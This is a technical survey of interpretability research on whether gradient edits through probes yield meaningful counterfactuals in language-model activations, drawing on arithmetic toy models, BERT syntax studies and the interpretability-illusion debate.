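An edited activation is several hundred numbers from the middle of a network, so nobody can judge it by eye the way anyone can look at an altered picture and see whether it still shows a 3. There is also no text to check it against, because it did not come from any text.

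An edited activation has no true label, so the model's later behaviour has to stand in for one. If the model behaves as though the property had its new value, the edit has worked as a counterfactual. If it behaves as though the property still had its old value, the probe is wrong about the edited activation, which is therefore an adversarial example. If the model's answer fits no value of the property, the edit has probably damaged the activation.

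Even a successful edit to an activation is an intervention, not strictly a counterfactual, because it only replaces one vector with another. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a counterfactual in Judea Pearl's theory of causation requires working through the system again with its chance factors held fixed and one thing changed. Researchers generally say "counterfactual" anyway, which suggests more than they have established. The search does not guarantee that h′ is the vector the network would have computed if the subject had been plural.

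Because a probe and the model may rely on different features, Khorasani and colleagues drop the probe and follow the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for two possible next words, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". This avoids the mismatch, but it can't test a probe, because the search directly optimizes the output and a change in the output is therefore expected.

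Tucker and colleagues argued that their edits were not adversarial because both parses of an ambiguous sentence are valid targets. By Freiesleben's standard this is a good start, since it rules out the most obvious kind of misclassification. But a search can aim at a parse that is valid for the sentence and still end at an activation that only the probe associates with that parse. A valid target was not enough for their question-answering model, whose answers did not consistently follow the parse. The missing-word model's predictions did consistently follow it, which is a better defence of the edits to that model.

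### A test with known answers

It is hard to judge an edit by the model's behaviour when nobody knows what the model computes. If an edit doesn't change the behaviour as expected, the probe may detect something the model doesn't use, or the model may use the property and the edit may have missed it. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, could distinguish these cases because they trained small models on arithmetic and established by other methods which quantities the models used.

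Their first model was a single-layer transformer with activations of 128 numbers. Given two numbers a and b, each between 0 and 112, it had to compute a² − b² modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). Two natural ways to do this are to subtract b² from a², or to multiply a + b by a − b.

All the evidence indicated that the model used a² and b² rather than a + b and a − b. Lepori and colleagues introduced circuit probing, which searches for a subset of a layer's weights, called a circuit, whose outputs cluster by the value of a chosen variable. They then remove the circuit to test whether the model needed it. Removing the circuit for either square cut the model's accuracy from 100% to less than 1%, about the level of guessing. The method found no circuit for a + b or a − b. Further training also supported this conclusion, as the model learned to compute a² alone faster than an untrained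 model did, and a + b more slowly.

A third method, boundless distributed alignment search, learns which directions in the activation carry a variable and changes the activation along them. For a = 5 and b = 3, the correct answer is 25 − 9 = 16. If an edit changes a² from 25 to 49 and leaves everything else alone, the model should answer 40. Lepori and colleagues counted how often this happened with the alignment search and with Tucker and colleagues' gradient edits. For the gradient edits through linear probes, the results were:

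| Variable | Probe accuracy | Edits that reached the target reading | Edits that gave the expected answer | Expected answer with alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 100% | 100% | 1% | 98% |
| −b² | 100% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| a + b | 0% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| a − b | 0% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

The gradient edits did no better for the variables the model uses than for those it doesn't. Nonlinear probes did no better on the squares, again with 1%. Yet the probes for a² and −b² were perfectly accurate, and the alignment search showed that edits with the right effect exist. The comparison is a little unfair to the gradient search, because the alignment search is trained on the model's outputs and the probe isn't. But that difference is also the point at issue, because nothing in a search guided only by the probe favors edits that the model can use.

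The table also shows that an edit reaching its target reading means little. The search could push the linear probes for a + b and a − b to any target, even though those probes were useless.

In the Othello model, edits at a single layer could fail because later layers restored the old board from earlier moves. That cannot be the explanation here, because the model has only one layer and so has no later attention step that could copy the old value from another token.

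The second experiment included a control. A model learned two tasks, and a token at the start of the input indicated which one to perform. Task 1 depended on the remainders of a divided by 29 and b divided by 31, and Task 2 on the remainders of a divided by 29 and c divided by 23, so one of the three numbers was irrelevant to each task. Linear probes could read only the variables that the current task used, but nonlinear probes could also read the irrelevant one.

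Lepori and colleagues then edited the activations through the nonlinear probes, and every edit made the probe read the target value. When the task used the edited variable, the model gave the expected new answer only 2% to 3% of the time. When the task did not use it, the edit should not have changed the answer, but the model kept its original answer only about 2% of the time.

A researcher would have wrongly concluded that the model uses all three variables on both tasks if they checked only whether the output changed, or that it uses none of them if they required the correct new answer. The alignment search, by contrast, produced the expected answer 93% to 94% of the time for the variables each task uses.

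Lepori and colleagues concluded that the gradient edits act more as adversarial examples for the probe than as meaningful counterfactuals. That is right about the probe, which gave a confident reading of a value the model did not act on. But an ordinary adversarial example leaves the property itself unchanged, as when a misclassified turtle is still a turtle. Here the edits removed the model's old answer as well as the probe's old reading. Lepori and colleagues described the edits in their first experiment as "destroying the embedding with respect to the underlying model", which seems more exact.

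Other kinds of edits can do this kind of damage too. In the first experiment, Lepori and colleagues also used a method that erases any information about a variable that a linear probe could recover. Erasing a + b after the attention step cut the model's accuracy to 35%, even though the model does not use a + b.

### How far the arithmetic result reaches

Linear probes failed just as badly as nonlinear ones in the first experiment, so the failure is not specific to nonlinear probes. The second experiment tested gradient edits through nonlinear probes only. Both experiments used one-layer models. Lepori and colleagues also applied circuit probing to GPT-2 and found a circuit for matching verbs to their subjects in the smaller of two versions, but they tested gradient edits only on the arithmetic models.

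The search settings may also have contributed. Lepori and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand times the 0.0001 that Tucker and colleagues used. The rates are not directly comparable, because the models' activations may differ in scale, but large steps can carry an activation well past the probe's boundary and into a region where the rest of the model no longer works properly. Repeating the experiment with smaller steps, or with a penalty on distance, would show how much of the damage comes from moving the activation too far.

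The task was also demanding, because the edit had to produce a specific one of the 57 values that a square modulo 113 can take. In Othello each board square has only three possible states, and in the "was/were" sentences it was enough to shift probability towards the right group of words. Nonlinear probes passed the test in both settings, so the arithmetic result does not show that gradient edits usually fail or that nonlinear probes always misdirect them.

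It does show that an edit can fail even when the probe is perfectly accurate, its reading changes completely and the model certainly uses the variable. The irrelevant variable in the second experiment is worth copying because editing it should have no effect. If the output changes anyway, the search is damaging the activation, and similar damage may explain changes in the output after other edits.

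## Why can a probe's reading and the model's behaviour change separately?

A linear probe reduces the hundreds or thousands of numbers in an activation to one weighted sum, while the model's later layers combine the same numbers in other ways. Most changes to the activation therefore affect the probe's reading and the model's behaviour by different amounts, and some affect only one of them.

### The distance to a threshold

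An edit d, added to the activation h, changes a linear probe's score by w·d. This equals ‖w‖ ‖d‖ cos θ, where ‖w‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. For a given length, the edit has the largest effect when it lies along w. The shortest edit that brings the score from s to a threshold t is therefore

d = (t − s) w / ‖w‖²

and its length is |s − t| / ‖w‖. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, obtain the same edit as a special case of a formula for steering, the case in which a step costs the same in every direction.

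As an example with invented numbers, suppose h has 4,096 entries of size about 1, so its length is about √4096 = 64. Suppose also that w has length 2, the score is 3 and the threshold is 0. The shortest edit that brings the score to the threshold then has length 1.5, which is 2.3% of the length of h, and it changes a typical entry by about 0.02. A random direction has a cosine of roughly 1/64 with w, so an edit along it would have to be about 64 times as long, or 96, which is longer than h. A probe can therefore withstand a lot of random noise even when a small edit along w would move its score across the threshold.

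The 2.3% does not prove that the probe is fragile. If harmful requests score about 3 and harmless ones about −3, their average activations are only 3 units apart along w, and the edit covers half of that gap. A step that large may strongly affect the later layers. The percentage also depends on the coordinates. Picozzi (2026) points out in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that a model's behaviour does not single out any coordinate system for its activations. If someone multiplied one entry of h by 100 and divided the weights applied to it by 100, every output would stay the same, but the lengths would change.

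### Comparing the two responses

For the model, the counterpart of w is the Jacobian, J, a matrix of first derivatives with one row for each output under study and one column for each entry of h. Each number in J is the rate at which its row's output changes as its column's entry increases. An edit d changes the reading by w·d and changes the outputs by approximately Jd. This approximation is first-order, meaning that its error shrinks much faster than the edit does.

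For a single output, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", J has one row, j, and the output changes by about j·d. Edits at right angles to w don't change the reading, and edits at right angles to j don't change the output. If w and j are parallel, these are the same edits, so neither the reading nor the output can change without the other. If w and j are even slightly out of parallel, some edits change only the reading and others change only the output.

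The two-number example from earlier, with w = (1, 2) and j = (2, −1), is the extreme case. Since w·j = 2 − 2 = 0, an edit of any length along w would leave the output unchanged.

Between these extremes, the shortest edit to the reading changes the output by (t − s)(w·j) / ‖w‖². A gradient search through a linear probe therefore tests whether w and j are aligned enough for the edit to move the output in the expected direction, which is a much weaker condition than being parallel. Even if the cosine between them is 0.9, a very close match in a space of thousands of dimensions, an edit can reach the threshold without moving the output. The shortest such edit is 1/sin θ, or about 2.3, times as long as the shortest edit without that restriction. In the invented example its length would be 3.4, only about 5% of the length of h.

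When a model has several outputs and w is a weighted sum of J's rows, any edit that leaves every output unchanged also leaves the reading unchanged. If at least two of the rows are independent, an edit can still change the outputs without changing the reading, because at least one of those rows must point in a different direction from w. If w is not a weighted sum of the rows, an edit can also change the reading without changing any output.

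Tiwari and colleagues measured a similar gap between the probe's reading and the model's behaviour in their work on a truthfulness probe. When they removed the features that only the probe weighted heavily, its reading shifted by 24%. Removing the features it shared with the model shifted the reading by 5% but flipped more answers.

The first-order formula also means that the effects of an edit's parts add up. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) for experiments that copy part of an activation from one run of a model into another. If the parts are at right angles, their first-order effects sum to that of copying the whole activation. One part can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has the opposite effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, they trained a single direction to change the model's verdict on a movie review. Copying only that direction, just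 before the output, moved the verdict three times as far as copying the entire activation. A large effect along one direction is a poor guide to how much the output would change if the text itself were different, because the rest of the activation would change too.

### The behavioural null space

The behavioural null space is the set of changes to an activation that leave the model's later output unchanged. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, define it relative to a set X of activations. With g for the later layers, as before, it contains every edit d such that

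g(h + d) = g(h) for every h in X

This condition is stricter than Jd = 0, which covers only tiny edits to one activation. It becomes stricter as X grows, because an edit that does nothing in one context may change the output in another.

For a single weight matrix M, the condition reduces to Md = 0, and edits that satisfy it are easy to find. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives the example of the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, which computes hidden values and then multiplies them by an output matrix. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 numbers, so there are at least 2,304 independent directions in which changing the hidden values has no effect on anything that follows. A probe trained on the hidden values could put much of its weight on those directions.

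Whether an edit to the residual stream can leave the output unchanged depends on what counts as output. If the output is a single number, edits along all but one dimension leave it unchanged, to first order. If the output is the full set of scores for the next token, there may be no such edits. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) note in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model may have about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 2,000 to 8,000 entries in an activation. J then has far more rows than columns, and every edit might change some score a little.

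In practice, edits along most directions have very little effect on the model's output. Wang and colleagues combined J with the current token probabilities into a matrix, G, that predicts how far an edit shifts the distribution over next tokens. For an edit d, the predicted shift is ½ dᵀGd, expressed as KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Picozzi checked this formula for small edits in 11 models. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of the actual shift to the predicted one had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

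Wang and colleagues then estimated G's effective rank, a count of the directions that account for most of its influence. In GPT-2 Small it was 2% to 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or at most about eight directions. The figure for the larger models comes from an approximation that kept only 50 directions, so it could not have exceeded about 1.2%. The figure for GPT-2 Small is exact, so it is better evidence that most directions have little effect on the output, though a long enough edit along a weak direction can still change it.

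Some other evidence for a large null space is less convincing. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that if Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so infinitely many steering vectors have the same first-order effect as v. To test this, they added random vectors perpendicular to v in two language models, and classifiers for traits such as formality gave the resulting texts nearly the same ratings. But a vector perpendicular to v need not satisfy Jv₀ = 0. In their formality test on Qwen2.5-3B, steering shifted the next-token scores by 43.7 units, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length shifted them by another 40.9, even though the formality ratings stayed nearly the same.

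They also estimated that 86% to 94% of the dimensions are inert from how much activations vary over 200 prompts, but later layers can respond strongly to a direction along which ordinary activations hardly vary. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls a set of directions dormant if swapping in values from ordinary inputs barely affects the output but swapping in some other values changes it substantially.

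### Two copies of one property

A probe for a property can learn the wrong direction even if the model uses that property. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* explains this with an activation that contains the same information twice. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reduces the idea to a two-entry activation, h = (y, y).

Suppose a model stores the subject's number in two copies, as the vector (y, y), where y is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The later layers use only copy 1, so the model's output equals the first entry. A probe with w = (0, 1) reads only copy 2, and it classifies every sentence correctly. A gradient edit from plural to singular changes (1, 1) to (1, −1), and the model still produces a plural verb. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use number, even though the output depends only on number.

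More data would not help, because the copies agree on every ordinary sentence, and all probes with weights (a, 1 − a) give the same readings on these sentences. A common penalty on large weights favours (½, ½), a probe that averages the copies. The shortest edit that flips this probe's reading changes both entries equally, from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). The verb then becomes singular, so the probe passes the causal test.

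Its reading can still change separately from the output:

| Edited activation | Copy-2 probe | Averaging probe | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), no edit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −3) | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 3) | 3 | 1 | −1 |

At (1, −3), the averaging probe reads "singular" because of copy 2 alone, but the model still treats the subject as plural. At (−1, 3), the model's output has flipped but the probe's reading has not changed. The averaging probe is better validated than the copy-2 probe, but its reading is not secure, because security depends on every path through activation space and the gradient test follows only one.

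The averaging probe passes because it reads both copies, including the one the model uses. Its weight on the unused copy lets its reading change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Only a probe with weights along (1, 0) would avoid this, and to first order its reading would repeat the model's output.

More copies make it easier to change the probe's reading without changing the model's behaviour. With two copies, an edit that avoids the one the model uses has to be 41% longer than the plain gradient edit (4 units instead of 2.83). If the probe averages ten copies and the model uses one, the edit has to be only 5% longer.

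Trained networks store properties redundantly, though rarely as neat copies. Jiang trained small networks, with 128 numbers in each activation, to track quantities such as the depth of nested brackets. When Jiang removed a probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 cases. Jiang then kept removing directions, up to a limit of 100. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and network, a probe still did better than chance at that limit in at least some runs. Many of those directions probably held only faint traces of the property, so the result doesn't show that the networks stored 100 copies of it.

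The same experiment shows that removing a single direction can understate how much a network uses a property. On two of the tasks, removing only the probe's direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which alone would suggest that they hardly used the property. Removing the larger set of directions reduced their accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%.

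### Dropout probes

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* looked for redundancy in BERT and tried to design a probe that would cope with it. The researchers split each 768-number activation from the fourth layer into two halves and estimated how much information each contained about a word's depth in the parse tree. Their measure was mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The estimates below are in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits:

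| Version of BERT | First half | Second half | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing word | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Inference between sentences | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

If the two halves of the missing-word model's activations held different information about depth, the whole activation would contain at least 4.8 nats. The estimate for the whole is 2.7 nats, so at least 2.1 nats overlap. These figures are lower bounds estimated by neural networks, and a bound that was too low for the whole activation would exaggerate the overlap. But the gap is large in all three models, and the standard deviations are below 0.2.

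The proposed remedy was dropout, a training technique that sets a random share of a network's inputs to zero in each round. A probe that relies on one copy fails whenever dropout hides that copy, so it must learn to use the others too. The researchers trained three-layer probes for distance and depth this way. They then turned dropout off and, as Tucker and colleagues had done, made gradient edits towards each parse of an ambiguous sentence.

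In the missing-word model, standard depth probes again had little or no effect, but depth probes trained with 40% dropout clearly moved the predictions towards the chosen parse. The question-answering model matters more because the earlier study had found no consistent effects there. Edits made using probes trained with dropout shifted its answers in the expected direction. In one comparison at the second layer, standard distance probes shifted the probabilities by at most 2 percentage points, while probes with 50% dropout shifted them by roughly 20.

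The largest effects were on a new set of questions, such as who was tall in "I saw the men and the women were tall". The effects were smaller on the two kinds of sentence from the earlier study, about corrupt women and boys with telescopes, but still larger with dropout than without it. Longer training also increased the effect of the standard distance probes, which was small after up to 100 passes through the training data and smaller after the 30 passes used before.

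Better parsing cannot explain the improvement, because dropout made the probes less accurate. Damage is also an unlikely explanation, because edits towards different parses moved the answers in different directions. In another test, edits towards the correct parse improved the model's answers to questions such as "What was green?" after a sentence about keys by a cabinet. The results fit the two-copy account well, but they do not establish that the standard probes and the model had relied on separate copies.

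In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, none of the method's edits shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1 percentage point, although the activations of such a model contained as much information about depth as those of the question-answering model. These null results are stronger evidence than the earlier ones because the probes were more likely to cover whatever the models use, but they don't prove that the models ignore syntax.

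### From one activation to real text

The Jacobian describes the model's response near one activation, and the response can be quite different further away. Grant and colleagues describe a case in which later layers use only the sign of a number. Raising the number from 1 to 5 or lowering it to 0.1 doesn't change the output, so its entry in the Jacobian is zero. But lowering it to −0.1 does change the output, so someone looking only at the derivatives would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't depend on the number.

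The calculation also covers only one layer and one set of outputs. An edit that doesn't change the final output may still change activations at later layers, where another probe could detect it. It may also affect later tokens even if it has no effect on the next one, because the model attends to earlier positions. Including more outputs adds rows to J, so fewer edits have no effect. Even then, the probe's reading and the outputs always change together only if every row is parallel to w.

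The geometry also does not show that any text produces the edited activation. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt reproduces exactly. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit accepts only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are a finite set of points in a continuous space, and a steered activation would have to match one of them exactly. They therefore warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could produce the same behaviour.

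However, a prompt need not match the edited activation exactly to change the reading. Both the reading and the model's output scores vary smoothly with the activation, so a prompt that produced an activation close to the edited one would have nearly the same effect. The theorem does not establish how close real prompts can come.

In the two-copy example, whether any text can make the copy-2 probe fail depends on the early layers, f. If they write the same value to both copies for every possible text, no text can produce (1, −3), and the probe monitors the property perfectly even though the other copy drives the output. If some unusual wording makes the copies differ, the probe can fail on that text, and its accuracy on ordinary sentences would not have revealed this beforehand.

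## When an edit changes behaviour, what has been shown?

Suppose a gradient edit changes a probe's output from "singular" to "plural", and the model then gives a higher probability to "are" than to "is". This suggests that the model uses the subject's number and that the probe detects it, but the edit may have changed something else that also affects the verb, or it may have affected the verb through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text. Researchers have found examples of both.

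### Scoring an edit

Canby and colleagues score edits on completeness, which is how fully an edit changes the representation of the property it targets, and selectivity, which is how little it changes the representation of other properties. They estimate both with validation probes, which they train separately from the probe used for the edit. They can't use the editing probe to evaluate the edit, because the search continues until that probe gives the target reading. In Lepori and colleagues' arithmetic models, the edits reached the target every time, even through probes with 0% accuracy.

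Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's probabilities after the edit and complete certainty in the target value. The distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a single target value, completeness then works out as the probability that the validation probe gives to the target. Selectivity comes from a validation probe for some other property:

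selectivity = 1 − (shift in that probe's probabilities) / (largest possible shift)

Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), and call the result reliability.

Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject of a sentence plural, and a validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. For another noun in the same sentence, the probability of "plural" falls from 0.8 to 0.5. It could have fallen by as much as 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is 0.74. An edit that did nothing would have perfect selectivity but a completeness near 0. Its reliability would also be near 0, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.5.

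### Subjects and verbs in BERT

Canby and colleagues tested six kinds of edit on BERT with Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb depends on whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and the number of "keys" should make no difference. The edits targeted the subject's number and were meant to leave the other noun's number unchanged.

Canby and colleagues used 40% of the sentences to train the editing probes, another 40% to train the validation probes, and the rest for testing. In ordinary text, the grammatical number of one noun may be correlated with that of the other, so a probe for one can partly rely on the other. They removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data but left it in the editing probes' data, because a researcher would usually have to work with it.

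Three of the edits used standard attack algorithms, originally designed to fool image classifiers, to search through a nonlinear probe. FGSM takes a single step that moves every entry of the activation by the same amount, up or down, whichever lowers the probe's loss. PGD takes many smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. A fourth method, AlterRep, pushes the activation to the other side of the boundaries of several linear probes. The last two, INLP and RLACE, try to erase the property instead of changing its value. At the final layer, each method scored as follows at its most reliable setting:

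| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP (erasure) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (erasure) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

A selectivity of 0.40 means that the reading for the other noun moved, on average, 60% of the way it could have. FGSM changed the subject's number fairly thoroughly, but it also disturbed a property it was supposed to leave alone, possibly because it moves all 768 entries by the full amount, including those that barely affect the probe.

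AlterRep also differs from the gradient methods in using linear probes, so the comparison doesn't show that following a gradient is itself the problem. The ranking reversed in the earlier layers, 1 to 9, where all three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep. FGSM and PGD at layer 4 had the best scores of any method at any layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly in the early and middle layers, where many nonlinear steps still separate the activation from the output.

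They also ran the edited final-layer activations through the rest of BERT. Without an edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form 98.62% of the time. AlterRep brought this close to zero at most strengths, so the model nearly always switched to the other form. The gradient edits could match this, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where completeness was almost perfect and selectivity had fallen further. A researcher who tuned a gradient edit for the largest effect on the verb would therefore have chosen an edit that did more damage to the other noun's number.

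Validation probes also have limits. INLP and AlterRep had completeness scores of 0.33 and 1.00, even though they used the same linear classifiers. Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the validation probes were not trained on anything like an activation with its number erased. Their outputs on such activations may mean little. The same could be true of any edit that produces an unusual activation, and an edit that fools one probe may also fool another trained on similar data. Selectivity covers only the properties that researchers chose to check, and in this experiment they checked one.

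### Editing without a probe

Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), a method from Khorasani and colleagues, follows the gradient of the model's own output scores instead of a probe's. At the final layer, the gradient of the "are" score minus the "is" score is the difference between two rows of the model's output matrix, so it is the same vector for every sentence where the choice is between those two words. HDMI takes 30 steps along that vector.

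On the same agreement task, with the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the final-layer scores were:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, HDMI's reliability was 0.89. It also did well on most tasks from CausalGym, a benchmark built from pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical property. But on one test of the link between a word like "who" and a gap later in the sentence, its reliability on the Llama model was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM. Completeness on the agreement task fell from 0.94 to 0.74 when the edit only raised the score of the target word, without also lowering the score of the original word.

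Such an edit is designed to change the output, so it can test a probe only through the probe's reading afterwards. If the output changes and the reading doesn't, the probe has missed something the model uses. The copy-2 probe from the two-copy example would fail this way, because an edit along the output gradient would change only copy 1.

For a linear probe with weights w and an output with gradient j, an edit along j changes the probe's reading in proportion to w·j, the same quantity that determines the result of the original test. To first order, the probe-free edit therefore adds no information to a gradient search through a linear probe, though it can if the probe is nonlinear or the edit is large.

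The choice of layer further weakens the evidence from HDMI. The model predicts the next word directly from the final-layer activation, so a validation probe for a plural subject could succeed by detecting the plural verb the model is about to produce. Khorasani and colleagues' high completeness scores are compatible with the probe detecting either the subject's number or the upcoming verb. Making the same edit at a layer where the verb is not yet determined would be a better test.

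### A path that ordinary text leaves unused

An edit can score well on completeness and selectivity and still change the output in a way that reveals little about how the model works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls one such case an interpretability illusion. The case involves activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two texts and copies some or all of an activation from one run into the other. Here, the researcher copies only the part along a chosen direction.

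The paper illustrates the problem with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x. The first value equals the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is always 0, though changing it would change the output. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces the part of the hidden values that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the same part from a run with input 5. This changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction ignores the third value, which is the only one that carries the input to the output in an unedited run, even though the edit appears to have found where the network stores its input. Along this direction, the two runs differ only because of the first value,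 which has no effect on the output. The edit turns that difference into a change in the second value, which affects the output but doesn't vary in unedited runs.

A probe can have the same flaw. A linear probe with weights (1, 1, 0) reads x perfectly from every activation this network naturally produces. A gradient edit that moves its reading from 1 to 5 also ends at (3, 2, 1), so the probe passes the causal test. But ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a probe, because the second value never varies and putting weight on it doesn't improve the fit. Training with a penalty on large weights would produce the probe (½, 0, ½), whose gradient edit ends at (5, 0, 5), the activation the network computes for an input of 5. The risk is greater for methods that train a direction to change the model's output, because putting weight on the second value helps them do so.

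The researchers then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer here is "Mary", and the model needs to track whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains directions on the output, and found one direction for this property in the feed-forward part of a middle layer and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order and measured the percentage of the gap between the names' scores that disappeared. A result above 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

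| What they patched | Feed-forward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction, minus the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward part, editing one direction removed almost half the gap, although copying the whole activation slightly widened it. Most of the direction's effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of it that later steps ignore. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing that layer's feed-forward weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, all three edits had similar effects. The researchers argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything the model has computed at that token passes through it, so no signal can bypass the edit. This is somewhat reassuring for probes, which often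 read the residual stream.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object both to the word "illusion" and to the test for detecting one. Natural activations vary along directions that later steps ignore, so even a faithful direction usually has an ignored part, and removing that part can weaken the edit. They show this with the same small network, where the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out exactly the hidden value that carries x. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that direction changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

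This counterexample depends on Wu and colleagues having left the remaining vector at its shorter length. If they had rescaled it to length 1, the output would have been 5. The small network can't show that the original test works either, because it has only one output, so removing the ignored part turns every direction, including the misleading one, into a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* itself notes that the roles of the hidden values are artificial in this example, because rotating the coordinates would swap them.

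The dispute over GPT-2 is about what counts as an effect. The feed-forward direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a null result. They point out that the gap between the scores for the two names can shrink by half without changing any answers. The original paper had already answered this objection by arguing that several parts of a model often share a task, so a part that consistently removes almost half the gap is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

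Wu and colleagues are more convincing about a second experiment, in which the researchers trained directions to make a larger GPT-2 model answer factual prompts wrongly, such as by giving "Rome" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce the other fact's answer.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues trained their own directions for the order of the names, patching them changed the preferred name in about 4% of cases in the feed-forward part and 70% in the residual stream. The strongest evidence for the original warning does not depend on the disputed test. Patching a single direction in the feed-forward part changed the scores substantially, but copying the whole activation, which includes everything that differs between the two runs at that location,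 did not.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz turned this comparison into a general check. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so its effect shows how the model itself uses the difference between two texts at that location. They asked how often a trained direction has a larger effect than this copying does, and why.

Suppose the activation changes by (1, 0) between the two texts, and the output's gradient is (1, 1). Copying the whole activation, or only the part along (1, 0), changes the output by 1. But copying the part along the direction halfway between the change and the gradient changes the output by 1.21, because this edit also changes the second entry, which affects the output but is the same in both texts. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole activation has no effect, while copying the part along the halfway direction changes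 the output by 0.5. The feed-forward direction in GPT-2 fits this pattern.

When all pairs of texts share one output gradient, the largest possible ratio of a direction's effect to that of the whole activation is, to first order,

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the average change in the activation and the gradient. For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which allows a ratio of about 3.3.

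Whether a method gets that far depends on how it is trained. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained alignment search in 14 models to make the second text's answer as probable as possible. At the last activation before the output, the trained direction had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median ratio of the two effects ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 across models. They then changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of the whole activation. The median difference from that effect was 3.0%, so most of the excess had come from the original objective.

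The pattern was similar inside the six smallest models, where trained directions had a larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, they changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no detectable positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small. Much of the excess came from changes in attention, which lets one token draw on the activations of others. Holding the attention patterns fixed removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of copying whole activations.

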